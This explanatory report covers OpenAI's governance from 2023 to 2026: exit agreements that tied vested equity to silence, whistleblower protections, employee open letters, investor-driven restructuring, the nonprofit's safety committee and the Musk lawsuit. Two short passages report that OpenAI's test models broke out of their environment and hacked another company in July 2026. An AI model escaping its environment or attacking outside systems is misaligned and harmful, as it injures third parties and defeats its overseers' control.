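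The directors might also have waited for the tender offer to close. Employees who had already been paid for their shares would have had less to fear. But the investors would have paid a price based on Altman's leadership while the directors were secretly preparing to end it, and could have accused OpenAI of concealing important information. A board that organises regular share sales for its staff will often face this difficulty when it has bad news to deliver.

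It is hard to say how much difference better preparation would have made. If the board had explained its reasons publicly, found a committed successor and briefed Microsoft beforehand, it might have kept enough of the staff to survive. But a popular chief executive and a rich partner willing to employ everyone would still have been hard to overcome.

The directors' legal power still gave them some leverage. Nobody could simply remove them, so Altman's supporters needed their agreement. The directors secured an independent review, kept D'Angelo on the board and kept Altman off it. Toner later pointed out that this was neither of the two outcomes presented to the staff. The gains were modest, though. Campbell worried that the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience with safety, and the board gave Altman back his seat in March 2024, after WilmerHale finished its review.

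## OpenAI's exit agreements and the price of criticism, 2024

About two months after Sam Altman rejoined OpenAI's board, the public learned that the company's exit agreements made departing employees' shares depend on a promise never to criticise it. Such terms also affect the board, because directors rely heavily on what employees are willing to tell them when judging whether a lab is keeping to its mission. In 2023, for example, the case against Altman had come largely from his own executives.

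### What leavers had to sign

*ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) broke the story in Vox on 17 May. OpenAI gave departing employees a general release that waived their legal claims against the company and bound them to nondisclosure and non-disparagement terms. According to the passage quoted by Willison (2024), the terms forbade former employees to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives or to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity.

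A company that wants a departing employee's silence normally offers something extra for it, such as severance pay. OpenAI instead made silence a condition of keeping vested shares, which are pay for work already done. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

Vox followed up on 22 May with leaked documents that showed how the company applied the terms. A separation letter signed by Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, gave departing employees 60 days to sign the release or lose their vested units. But in two cases the papers expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. When one person asked for another week, OpenAI's representative insisted on the deadline. The company wrote to another, who wanted two more weeks, that not signing "could impact your equity". Most former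 employees gave in and signed.

One former employee refused to sign and took legal advice, and OpenAI then changed its threat. In later documents, it no longer warned him that he might lose his units, but told him that unless he signed he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events".

OpenAI drew these powers from the founding documents of the company through which employees held their stakes. The documents let it reduce the vested equity of anyone it dismissed to zero and decide at its sole discretion who could take part in tender offers. It could also make former employees sell their stakes at any time for "fair market value", according to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024). Some feared that this could mean $0, because that was the fair market value they had reported to the tax authorities at each grant. A zero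 value at grant is common for units that pay out only from later profits, and it wouldn't by itself set the price of a later buy-out. OpenAI said that it had never forced anyone to sell at $0.

### Why a ban on selling could be enough

OpenAI's former staff depended on sales the company arranged to turn their equity into cash, whereas a former Google employee who falls out with the company can sell her shares on the stock exchange without asking anyone. OpenAI told staff it would try to hold about one tender offer a year, if business and markets allowed, and by June 2024 it had held three. Someone shut out of these sales would own a valuable asset but could not use it to buy a house, pay for a lawyer or move into safer investments.

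The engineer from the first section had $15 million in vested shares. Suppose she leaves and can sell up to $2 million in each annual tender offer, the limit for former OpenAI employees in at least two rounds. Over three years she could collect $6 million before tax. If she refuses to sign the exit agreement and the company excludes her, she collects nothing, though she still owns shares worth $15 million on paper. She would then have to wait for a stock market listing, and OpenAI had none planned in 2024.

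Exclusion would not have made her stake worthless. OpenAI's valuation rose roughly tenfold between the sale that closed in early 2024 and May 2026, so a former employee who could wait to sell might have ended up far richer. But nobody could count on that in 2024, and few people with nearly all their savings in one company can comfortably wait for years.

A ban on selling was also easier for OpenAI to use than a threat to cancel equity. A former employee can challenge a cancellation in court as a loss of property. To exclude someone from a sale, OpenAI only had to leave their name off the list of sellers, and it could still say truthfully that it had never taken back anyone's equity. The threat also continued after former employees signed their exit agreements. To take part in a sale, they had to comply with "all applicable company policies, as determined by OpenAI", so each new tender offer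 gave them another reason to stay quiet.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI excluded a critic from a sale. It told CNBC that all eligible current and former employees had been able to sell at the same price, whatever they had signed on leaving. That statement does not rule out that OpenAI treated some critics as ineligible. Former employees still had less access to those two rounds, since they could sell only up to $2 million each, compared with $10 million for current employees, and usually had to wait months longer.

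OpenAI had ordinary commercial reasons for some of this. It said it dealt with current staff first to avoid delays. Former employees who had joined competitors had to sell in separate private deals because the law requires a company to give everyone in a tender offer the same information. In earlier rounds, that information had included unannounced terms with Microsoft. Doug Brayley, a lawyer at Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that private companies generally have wide discretion over resales of their shares. OpenAI was unusual in using this discretion to obtain a promise of silence.

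### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher whose job included forecasting AI progress. He came to think that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2027 and that advanced AI would probably do humanity catastrophic harm. In 2023 he urged Altman to "pivot to safety" and spend more time and resources guarding against the risks. By Kokotajlo's account, Altman claimed to agree but little changed. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024, telling colleagues that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly".

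He also refused to sign the exit papers. His vested equity was worth about $1.7 million, according to a New York Times story carried by the NZ Herald, and he was prepared to lose all of it. He estimated at the time that it made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He said he wanted to stay free to criticise OpenAI later, although he did not yet know what he would want to say. He was unsure whether the sacrifice had been worth it.

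He was still bound by confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined, but he could give his opinion of the company and describe some of what he had seen. He told the Times that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. He had heard this from others, and Microsoft disputed it at the time. If he had signed the exit agreement, he would have risked losing $1.7 million by raising the matter.

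Kokotajlo's case shows that someone could refuse to sign, and roughly what it might cost, but it is a poor guide to how others would behave. He believed the technology was likely to cause a catastrophe within years, which makes money in the distant future less attractive and silence harder to justify. A less worried colleague with the same share of savings at stake could reasonably have signed.

### What OpenAI changed

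Altman apologised the day after Vox's first story. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity and never would, that the provision should not have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

The leaked documents made Altman's claim that he hadn't known about the clauses hard to accept in full. He had signed the holding company's founding documents in April 2023, and all three signatures on the page were his. The signatures show that he formally approved the terms, but they don't prove that he knew about the clauses, because chief executives do sign long legal documents that they haven't read closely. OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses could have got there without his knowledge.

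On 23 May OpenAI told former employees in a memo that it had not cancelled their vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. Kokotajlo therefore stood to keep the stake he had been ready to give up. OpenAI also released former employees from their non-disparagement promises, except where the company had promised not to disparage them in return. It did not disclose how many people remained bound under this exception.

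The memo did not specify who could sell shares, and in June OpenAI changed those rules too. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) describes the document that made the change.

| Issue | Earlier practice | Rules announced in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Most that one person could sell | $10 million for current staff and $2 million for former staff, in at least two rounds | The same limit for everyone |
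| Order of sale | Former staff usually sold months later | Equal participation, but current staff come first if buyers want too few shares |
| Former staff at competitors | Private deals outside the tender offer | The same terms as other former staff |
| Forced buy-out of leavers | OpenAI's documents allowed it at any time | OpenAI will not enforce the clause |
| Rounds for giving shares to charity, with tax benefits | Probably open to current staff only | No change announced |

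Fortune (2024) reported that the looser rules applied to the tender offer at the end of that year. Vox had also called for a promise never to exclude anyone for refusing to sign a document or for criticising the company. OpenAI had said only that it did not expect its practice to change. Treating all sellers equally removed most of the threat, but OpenAI had adopted that policy under pressure and might later revise it.

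In 2025 some former employees publicly opposed OpenAI on a larger matter, petitioning two state attorneys general to stop its restructuring. *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control* (O'Brien and Beaty, 2025) covers their campaign.

### The right to warn, and what the law now protects

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, widely known as "right to warn". They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (quoted in Barrabi, 2024, *DOOMSD(A.I.) ALERT*). The signatories called on companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to suppress criticism, to set up an anonymous process for reporting risks, and to support "a culture of open criticism". Several serving OpenAI employees endorsed the letter anonymously because, Kokotajlo said, they feared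 retaliation.

Their lawyer, Lawrence Lessig, pointed out that whistleblower protections usually cover people who report something illegal, while much of what worries AI researchers is legal. OpenAI replied that employees already had ways to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline.

In a letter that became public in July 2024, anonymous whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to investigate OpenAI's employment and exit agreements. An SEC rule bars companies, including private ones, from impeding people who want to report possible securities violations to the agency. The whistleblowers argued that OpenAI broke this rule by requiring staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and by making them waive SEC whistleblower rewards. OpenAI said its policies protected lawful disclosures. The SEC had announced no penalty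 by the end of 2025. It normally investigates in private, so outsiders cannot tell whether it rejected the complaint or was still looking into it.

California has since met part of the letter's demands. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. It also bars frontier developers from using contracts or retaliation to stop certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if no law has been broken. This protection covers only employees whose work is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report to the authorities or to suitable people inside the company, not to the press.

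Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. It would protect a wider range of AI workers who report serious dangers to the government or their employer, and would make contracts that waive this protection unenforceable. Congress had not passed it by the end of that year.

### Employees who speak while they own shares

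Equity does not reliably keep employees quiet. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its test models had broken out of their environment and hacked another company, more than a thousand shareholding employees warned about their own industry in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatories that day, according to Stan (2026) in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and the number continued to rise. The letter warned of "a real risk" that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI research.

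The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of his co-founders, who have as much money at stake in their company as anyone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had resigned for a few days in support of Altman in 2023, also signed. Some people added blunt comments in a personal capacity, including Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, who described the world as "locked in a deadly race".

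But most of the employees who signed the open letter risked little by doing so. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic both made supportive statements. The signers accused no company of misconduct and did not ask any company to slow down alone. As thezvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, they asked only for the means to carry out a slowdown, not for an immediate one. Limits on every lab would also hurt the value of an employee's shares less than limits on her employer alone.

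Signing the employees' call to slow AI may have been harder at Meta. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published his opposition to the idea on the same day, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), yet Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed. But Meta is a listed company, so it cannot punish critics by excluding them from a tender offer.

According to a rough count reproduced by thezvi, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed the letter, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI lab DeepMind. Of the three, only Google's employees could sell their vested shares freely, so Google should have had the highest rate if the inability to sell were the main thing keeping people quiet. The comparison is weak, because the staff totals come from LinkedIn and Anthropic's leaders had signed, but it suggests that for a letter of this kind, an employer's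 attitude matters more than whether staff can sell their shares.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is better evidence of independence. He warned on X that the people developing AI sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade ends, and the post drew more than 115 million views. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that he had worked at Anthropic for four months and that employees' stock started vesting after six. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told her.

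Unlike Kokotajlo, Coxon gave up shares he had not yet earned, under an ordinary vesting rule, and nothing suggests that Anthropic demanded his silence. The amount is not public. He would have kept some equity at OpenAI, because it had dropped its own six-month wait for vesting the previous December, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025).

Coxon also still owned equity in OpenAI, where he had worked before, but he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly", as quoted in Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. OpenAI's old exit terms could have made such criticism very expensive for him. His charge was general, however. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors, but worried about what it might do under pressure.

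*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and did not resign, publicly replied that Coxon was right and that the company did not yet have a plan. This counts for more than signing a letter his employer had endorsed, because he was agreeing with a critic of his company just before it listed its shares.

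### What can be inferred about those who stay silent

These cases show that owning shares does not always prevent employees from speaking. They cannot show how many people it deters, because people who decide not to speak usually leave no trace. OpenAI's old terms barred departing employees from even mentioning the agreement, so before May 2024 outsiders could not tell a contented former employee from one who was afraid to talk.

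Former employees' silence is not evidence of hidden misconduct. Many who signed the exit papers probably had no wish to criticise OpenAI, and others may have been bound by confidentiality or loyal to friends who still worked there. Departures are also ambiguous. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported Kokotajlo's August 2024 estimate that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on long-term risks had left within months. Departures on that scale are a warning sign, but a board cannot tell from them what went wrong.

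Current employees also risk losing their jobs. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, says the company reprimanded him for sending the board a memo about its poor security and later dismissed him over an alleged leak. thezvi cautions in *OpenAI #8* that this is only Aschenbrenner's side of the story, though OpenAI had not responded more than a week after he told it. If his account is accurate, taking a concern to the board was risky. At the time, the company's documents also allowed it to cancel the vested equity of anyone it dismissed.

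The people with the most equity are often senior and long-serving, and they tend to know the most about how a lab makes safety decisions. Even if only a few of them stayed quiet for financial reasons, the board could lose some of its best-informed sources.

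## OpenAI's investors and its restructuring, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's early investors had accepted limits on their returns and control by a nonprofit board. From 2024 the company sought far more money from investors, who made much of it conditional on a new structure. OpenAI first proposed ending the nonprofit's control. After former employees protested and two state attorneys general pressed for changes, the company adopted a structure in October 2025 that removed the limits on returns but kept the nonprofit in control.

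### Investment on condition of a new structure

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. Thrive Capital, which had led the 2023 tender offer, also led this round. According to press reports at the time, the investors bought notes that would turn into ordinary stock once OpenAI became a conventional company without caps on returns. If that did not happen within two years, they could ask for their money back.

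This was a primary sale, so OpenAI itself received the money and would have owed any refund. It reportedly lost about $5 billion in 2024, and by the October 2026 deadline it would probably have spent the whole sum on chips and salaries. It would then have had to pay any refund out of its next funding round, and new investors rarely want their money used to repay earlier investors.

But a right to reclaim the original sum is only worth using if the investment has done badly. By October 2025 OpenAI's valuation had roughly tripled, so an investor who took the refund would have given up a large gain. With the company doing well, the refund clause mainly gave investors a reason to reopen negotiations.

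SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, set a stronger condition. In March 2025 it led a commitment of up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, and planned to pass $10 billion of the commitment on to other investors. OpenAI would get $10 billion within weeks and the rest around the end of the year. SoftBank disclosed that the total would fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by 31 December 2025. OpenAI therefore risked losing $20 billion, about three times the entire October 2024 round, while it was signing contracts for data centres.

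OpenAI's executives negotiated these terms and wanted ordinary stock themselves, since it is easier to sell to investors and to offer to staff, so investors did not simply force the restructuring on an unwilling company. A deadline can also help management in an argument with its own board. The deals meant that a vote to keep the capped structure, which directors could previously have cast without penalty, would now cost the company billions of dollars. The nonprofit's directors had to judge what served the mission under this financial pressure, which OpenAI had itself agreed to.

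### Why investors disliked the old structure

The caps on returns troubled later investors more than the first ones, because OpenAI had always intended to give later investors lower multiples. Someone who bought at the $157 billion valuation could not have hoped for a hundredfold return anyway, since OpenAI would have had to be worth nearly $16 trillion. But investors in a company that loses billions are paying mostly for the small chance of an enormous success, and a low cap takes away part of the payoff if that happens.

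Stakes in the old structure were also hard to value. Each partner had negotiated a separate cap on its returns, and what an investor received depended on what OpenAI owed to everyone else. Staff held profit units, which are not listed on any stock exchange and are hard to compare with another company's shares. In December 2024 OpenAI said that investors wanted to back it but at this scale needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness".

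Under nonprofit control, investors had no vote on who ran the company, and the directors had no duty to protect investors' returns. Most investors had probably treated this as a formality until November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman without consulting them. The dismissal gave them good reason to ask for a board that had to at least consider their interests.

OpenAI could have satisfied investors who wanted uncapped, ordinary stock and still let its nonprofit choose the directors. Its first plan did not separate the terms of the stock from control of the board.

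### From the first plan to the retreat of May 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that would run the whole business. The nonprofit would receive shares in the PBC and spend the proceeds on charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. It would be rich but have no say over how OpenAI built AI. Not For Private Gain later described the proposal as a typical PBC alongside an entirely separate nonprofit, with no explicit connection to AI safety or security.

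The price of the nonprofit's assets was also in dispute. In February 2025 a group of investors led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for them, and the board rejected the offer. Musk owned a competing AI company, and OpenAI considered the bid an attempt to disrupt its plans. Still, the bid made it harder for OpenAI to value the assets at much less.

In April twelve former employees asked the court in Musk's lawsuit for permission to file a brief on the restructuring. They included Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers, and Rosie Campbell, who had signed the staff's 2023 letter in support of Altman. They argued that nonprofit control was central to OpenAI's mission and that the company had used it to recruit people like them. Later that month, former employees signed the first "Not For Private Gain" letter with academics including the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton.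 The signatories asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the restructuring.

The letter's signatories did not accept that a large payment to the nonprofit would make up for its loss of control. If the nonprofit's purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, then control over a company that may build AGI serves that purpose better than grants for schools and hospitals. Money could replace that control only if it could buy influence over the technology some other way, and it is hard to see how.

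OpenAI changed course on 5 May 2025, when it announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, and Rob Bonta, California's. Jennings had begun her review on 9 October 2024, within days of the $6.6 billion round. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chair, has also credited discussions with the two offices. The attorneys general could have sued to block the conversion. Even an unsuccessful case might have lasted beyond SoftBank's deadline, so the investors' conditions gave the regulators leverage too.

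OpenAI held to its plan to remove the caps on investors' profits. Altman told staff that the capped-profit structure had made sense when it looked as though one AGI project might dominate, but no longer did with many strong AGI companies. He said the company would have "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock".

The dispute continued after OpenAI revised its plan. On 15 May OpenAI (2025) wrote to Bonta about a petition against the restructuring and maintained that it "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations". Not For Private Gain objected in a second letter that the new corporation's directors would no longer have a primary duty to the mission unless OpenAI wrote one into the certificate of incorporation. It added that the right to choose directors would not alone allow the nonprofit to ensure that they put the mission first. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG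 Bonta and AG Jennings* went further and urged the attorneys general to reject a plan to give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake. The consumer group argued that OpenAI had clearly been functioning as a for-profit business since at least November 2023, regardless of the nonprofit's formal powers.

### The recapitalisation of October 2025

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. It called the change a recapitalisation because existing owners exchanged their capped interests for stock in the new OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26%, which KPBS (2025) valued at $130 billion. Microsoft's 27% was worth slightly more. The Foundation also received a warrant, which gives it the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

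Fortune (2025) reported that, as part of the deal, Microsoft gave up its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud provider and any claim to the technology in OpenAI's consumer hardware, while OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until AGI is verified, whichever comes first. If OpenAI declares that it has reached AGI, a panel of independent experts must now verify the claim. The nonprofit's board could previously make that decision itself, and the decision determined what Microsoft could use, so the board lost one of its few direct means of limiting OpenAI's largest investor.

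SoftBank completed its investment in December 2025, paying in full even though the nonprofit still chose every director of the company. The investors evidently needed ordinary stock without caps more than an end to nonprofit control. They may also have concluded that this control mattered little after the nonprofit's board failed to remove Altman.

### What the attorneys general required

The two attorneys general agreed, on conditions, not to object to the recapitalisation, but they did not approve it as such. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Jennings hired independent counsel and the investment bank Moelis to examine whether the terms were fair to the charity. Bonta's office recorded its agreement with OpenAI in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated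 27 October.

The most important condition requires the directors of OpenAI Group to consider only the mission when they decide safety or security issues. The memorandum rules out "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". On these issues, the rule replaces the balancing duty that a PBC's board usually has. OpenAI put the rule in the company's certificate of incorporation, relying on section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, which lets a certificate change how a board manages a company.

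Suppose OpenAI has a new model ready, and three more months of testing would cost it $2 billion in sales. An ordinary PBC's board could weigh that loss against the danger to the public, but OpenAI Group's directors would have to ignore the loss to stockholders. The rule doesn't prevent them from arguing that the lost revenue would harm the mission, for instance by letting a less careful competitor take the lead. A board that wanted to release the model would probably make that kind of argument.

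The nonprofit also keeps its Safety and Security Committee. The committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, including by "halting the release of models or AI systems", even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. California's memorandum requires a contract between the nonprofit and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can oversee and review both the development and the release of models, but neither attorney general's document expressly gives it the power to stop a training run.

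The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, cannot be a director of OpenAI Group. He can attend its board meetings as an observer and receives all the information its directors receive, including any about safety and security. Unlike most of his colleagues, he therefore does not serve both the charity and the company.

The nonprofit holds its other powers through a special class of shares, Class N. The table lists the main powers and the duties that support them.

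| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to |
|---|---|
| Directors | The nonprofit alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors, and it can remove them |
| Mission | The company's mission is identical to the nonprofit's, and the company cannot change it without the nonprofit's written consent |
| Sale of the business | The nonprofit must approve any sale of the company or of its material assets |
| New voting stock | Apart from certain Class B shares, the company needs the nonprofit's approval to create stock that votes on directors |
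| Staff and technology | The company gives the nonprofit reasonable access to its models, research and employees without charge, and the nonprofit's board decides if they disagree |
| Separate directors | Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including Kolter, sit only on its board |
| Public reporting | The company publishes a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year |
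| Notice to California | The nonprofit gives 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or a material cut in its Class N rights |

Some of these conditions, such as the yearly public report, go well beyond what the law normally requires of a public benefit corporation. OpenAI must also pay for any experts California hires to review a major transaction, which partly addresses the concern that regulators lack money.

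These protections, however, depend on the nonprofit keeping its Class N shares, and the memorandum lets the nonprofit's board decide whether to give them up. The board could therefore end nonprofit control, and the attorney general would have only three weeks' warning to object. Both documents call the nonprofit's power to appoint directors "sole" but do not use that word for its power to remove them. Members of the public gained no right to enforce the protections. If OpenAI broke its promises, California would have to sue in San Francisco's Superior Court or argue that the state's agreement not to object had lapsed because OpenAI had supplied inaccurate information.

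### How the nonprofit has used its powers

The best evidence comes from Kolter's testimony in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. He told the court that the committee had twice formally requested a delay of a model. In many other cases it had asked for more data before its final review, which also delayed a release. According to Not For Private Gain, he also testified that the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority.

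So the committee does more than receive reports. But the public does not know which models it delayed, for how long or at what cost. A week's delay to finish a test is easy to accept, so the lack of pushback may mean that OpenAI respects the committee, or that the committee has never asked for anything expensive.

The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September 2026 that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the company. OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its approval right, or explained which decisions count as safety and security decisions. Not For Private Gain rated the company "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule because of how OpenAI handled the agents that hacked another company in July 2026. The rating is based on what went wrong. The directors' reasons are not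 public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the directors considered stockholders' financial interests.

Taylor chairs the boards of both the nonprofit and the public benefit corporation. At the trial he described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the corporation as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about whether the nonprofit had safety researchers, so he may only have meant that the corporation does the technical work. The description is still odd, because the nonprofit's most valuable legal power is to overrule the corporation on safety.

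Ten months after the recapitalisation, OpenAI had not named the second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board, which it had to do by late October 2026. It had appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Each runs a company that is a large enough customer to be featured on OpenAI's website. Someone whose company depends on OpenAI's products has some reason to prefer that new models arrive on time, though Vélez and Vince may well be able directors.

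### Did the nonprofit gain or lose?

On the favourable reading, the nonprofit exchanged an uncertain claim for an asset it can use now. Under the caps, it would have received the surplus only after OpenAI had paid investors and employees everything it owed them, which might never have happened. It now owns stock that Not For Private Gain valued at close to $200 billion in September 2026, and it still appoints the board. It also did much better than it would have under the December 2024 plan, which would have taken away all its authority over the company.

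Critics compare the outcome with OpenAI's previous structure, which entitled the nonprofit to everything above the caps. The nonprofit gave up that claim for about a quarter of the stock. Whether this was a good trade financially depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. In a simplified case, the combined caps of all investors and employees come to $1 trillion, the nonprofit keeps its 26%, and the warrant never pays out.

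| Total paid to all owners | Nonprofit's share with caps | Nonprofit's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The nonprofit does better under the new structure than under the old one only if total payments stay below about 1.35 times the combined caps. The total of the caps is not public. According to press reports from 2023, the caps were due to rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate they would double in about four years, so the nonprofit's payout under the old structure would have depended on an ever larger success.

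The nonprofit probably gained from the restructuring in most plausible futures where OpenAI performs like an ordinary company. But its old claim was worth most if AGI made OpenAI extraordinarily rich, and in that case the new structure gives it far less. Altman's reasonable answer is that competition among many AGI companies makes such profits unlikely. If he is right, though, the caps on returns would rarely have cost investors anything, and it is harder to see why investors needed them removed. The most likely explanation is that investors would not pay full price for capped stock, however remote the limit.

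A large stake also helps the public only when the Foundation spends it. In March 2026 the Foundation announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the next year, less than 1% of its wealth. American law requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets a year. Almost all of the Foundation's wealth is stock in a private company, so it cannot spend much without selling shares, which reduces its claim on later gains.

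The nonprofit kept the right to choose directors but accepted a weaker rule for most of their decisions. The old operating agreement put the mission above profit in every decision. The new certificate does so only for safety and security. On pricing, partnerships, advertising and many other matters, directors balance shareholders' interests against the public benefit and the interests of others affected, as in any public benefit corporation. Some of those commercial choices could affect the mission as much as a model's release date does.

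Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that even the remaining control is "illusory", because he saw no sign that the nonprofit had ever made the company follow its values. That was a little too strong, since the board had tried and failed to do so in 2023, when it dismissed Altman. The new arrangement may work better for small interventions, because a committee that delays a release for a few weeks does not threaten anyone's job or prompt employees to look for work elsewhere. Nobody has yet tested the arrangement with a decision that would cost OpenAI a large part of its revenue.

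### The $122 billion round of 2026

Within months, OpenAI closed its first very large investment round under the new structure. The March 2026 round totaled $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Amazon committed $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank committed $30 billion each. They received stock with no cap on returns, but no power to elect directors.

Some of the money again came with conditions. Amazon agreed to pay $15 billion at first and the other $35 billion only once OpenAI met certain requirements, which reportedly included a stock market listing or achieving AGI. In 2024 investors had used conditional funding to get a new corporate structure. With that structure in place, Amazon could use conditional funding to encourage a listing, which would let investors sell their shares. If the reports are right, a board that postponed a listing to deal with a safety problem could delay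 the $35 billion, which is more than five times what OpenAI raised in October 2024.

Amazon and Nvidia are also OpenAI's suppliers. OpenAI agreed to spend another $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over eight years and to use Amazon's chips, while Nvidia provides much of the hardware on which OpenAI trains its models. Both therefore gain from OpenAI's purchases as well as from a rise in its share price. If OpenAI decided to train fewer or smaller models, they could lose both sales and the value of their shares, whereas a financial investor might welcome the lower costs.

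The round diluted the Foundation's stake, because OpenAI issued new shares and the Foundation, as far as is known, bought none. If it held 26% of a company worth $730 billion before the round, it held about 22% afterwards, worth roughly $190 billion. The Foundation's power to appoint directors does not depend on the size of its stake, so OpenAI can keep raising capital without weakening the nonprofit's formal control. But each round adds owners who have invested large sums and have no vote, and they will look for other ways to influence the company.

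### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk helped found OpenAI, gave it $38 million and left its board in 2018. He sued in 2024. His main claim was breach of charitable trust, which occurs when someone accepts a gift for a charitable purpose and doesn't use it for that purpose. He alleged that Altman and Brockman had persuaded him to fund a nonprofit and then turned it into a business that enriched them and others. He also claimed unjust enrichment on the same grounds and accused Microsoft of aiding the breach of trust.

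According to Michigan Public (2026), if Musk had won, OpenAI and Microsoft could have had to pay up to $150 billion, which he wanted to go to OpenAI's nonprofit rather than to himself. He also wanted Altman and Brockman removed and the for-profit company dismantled. A complete victory would therefore have undone the recapitalisation and the investments that relied on it.

OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had made his donations without conditions. One of the lawyers, Sarah Eddy, argued that Musk "does not have a charitable trust to enforce". They also defended the restructuring as necessary to compete in an expensive race with Google DeepMind, as The Decoder (2026) reported.

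The evidence on mission and money was unflattering to both sides. Documents unsealed before the trial included a private journal from 2017 in which Brockman asked himself what would bring him a billion dollars. This suggests personal wealth was on the founders' minds well before OpenAI had a for-profit arm, although the journal does not establish why the board created that arm two years later. Musk wrote in a 2018 email that OpenAI would need billions of dollars a year. He had also proposed taking control of it, either through a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or by folding OpenAI into Tesla, his car company. Those proposals are hard to reconcile with a belief that OpenAI must remain a pure charity. Both sides seem to have concluded by 2018 that donations would not be enough, and to have disagreed mostly about who should be in charge.

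On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation, a nine-member jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Because the verdict form required them to stop at that finding, the jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed the claims "as untimely" (Fortune, 2026, quoting CNBC).

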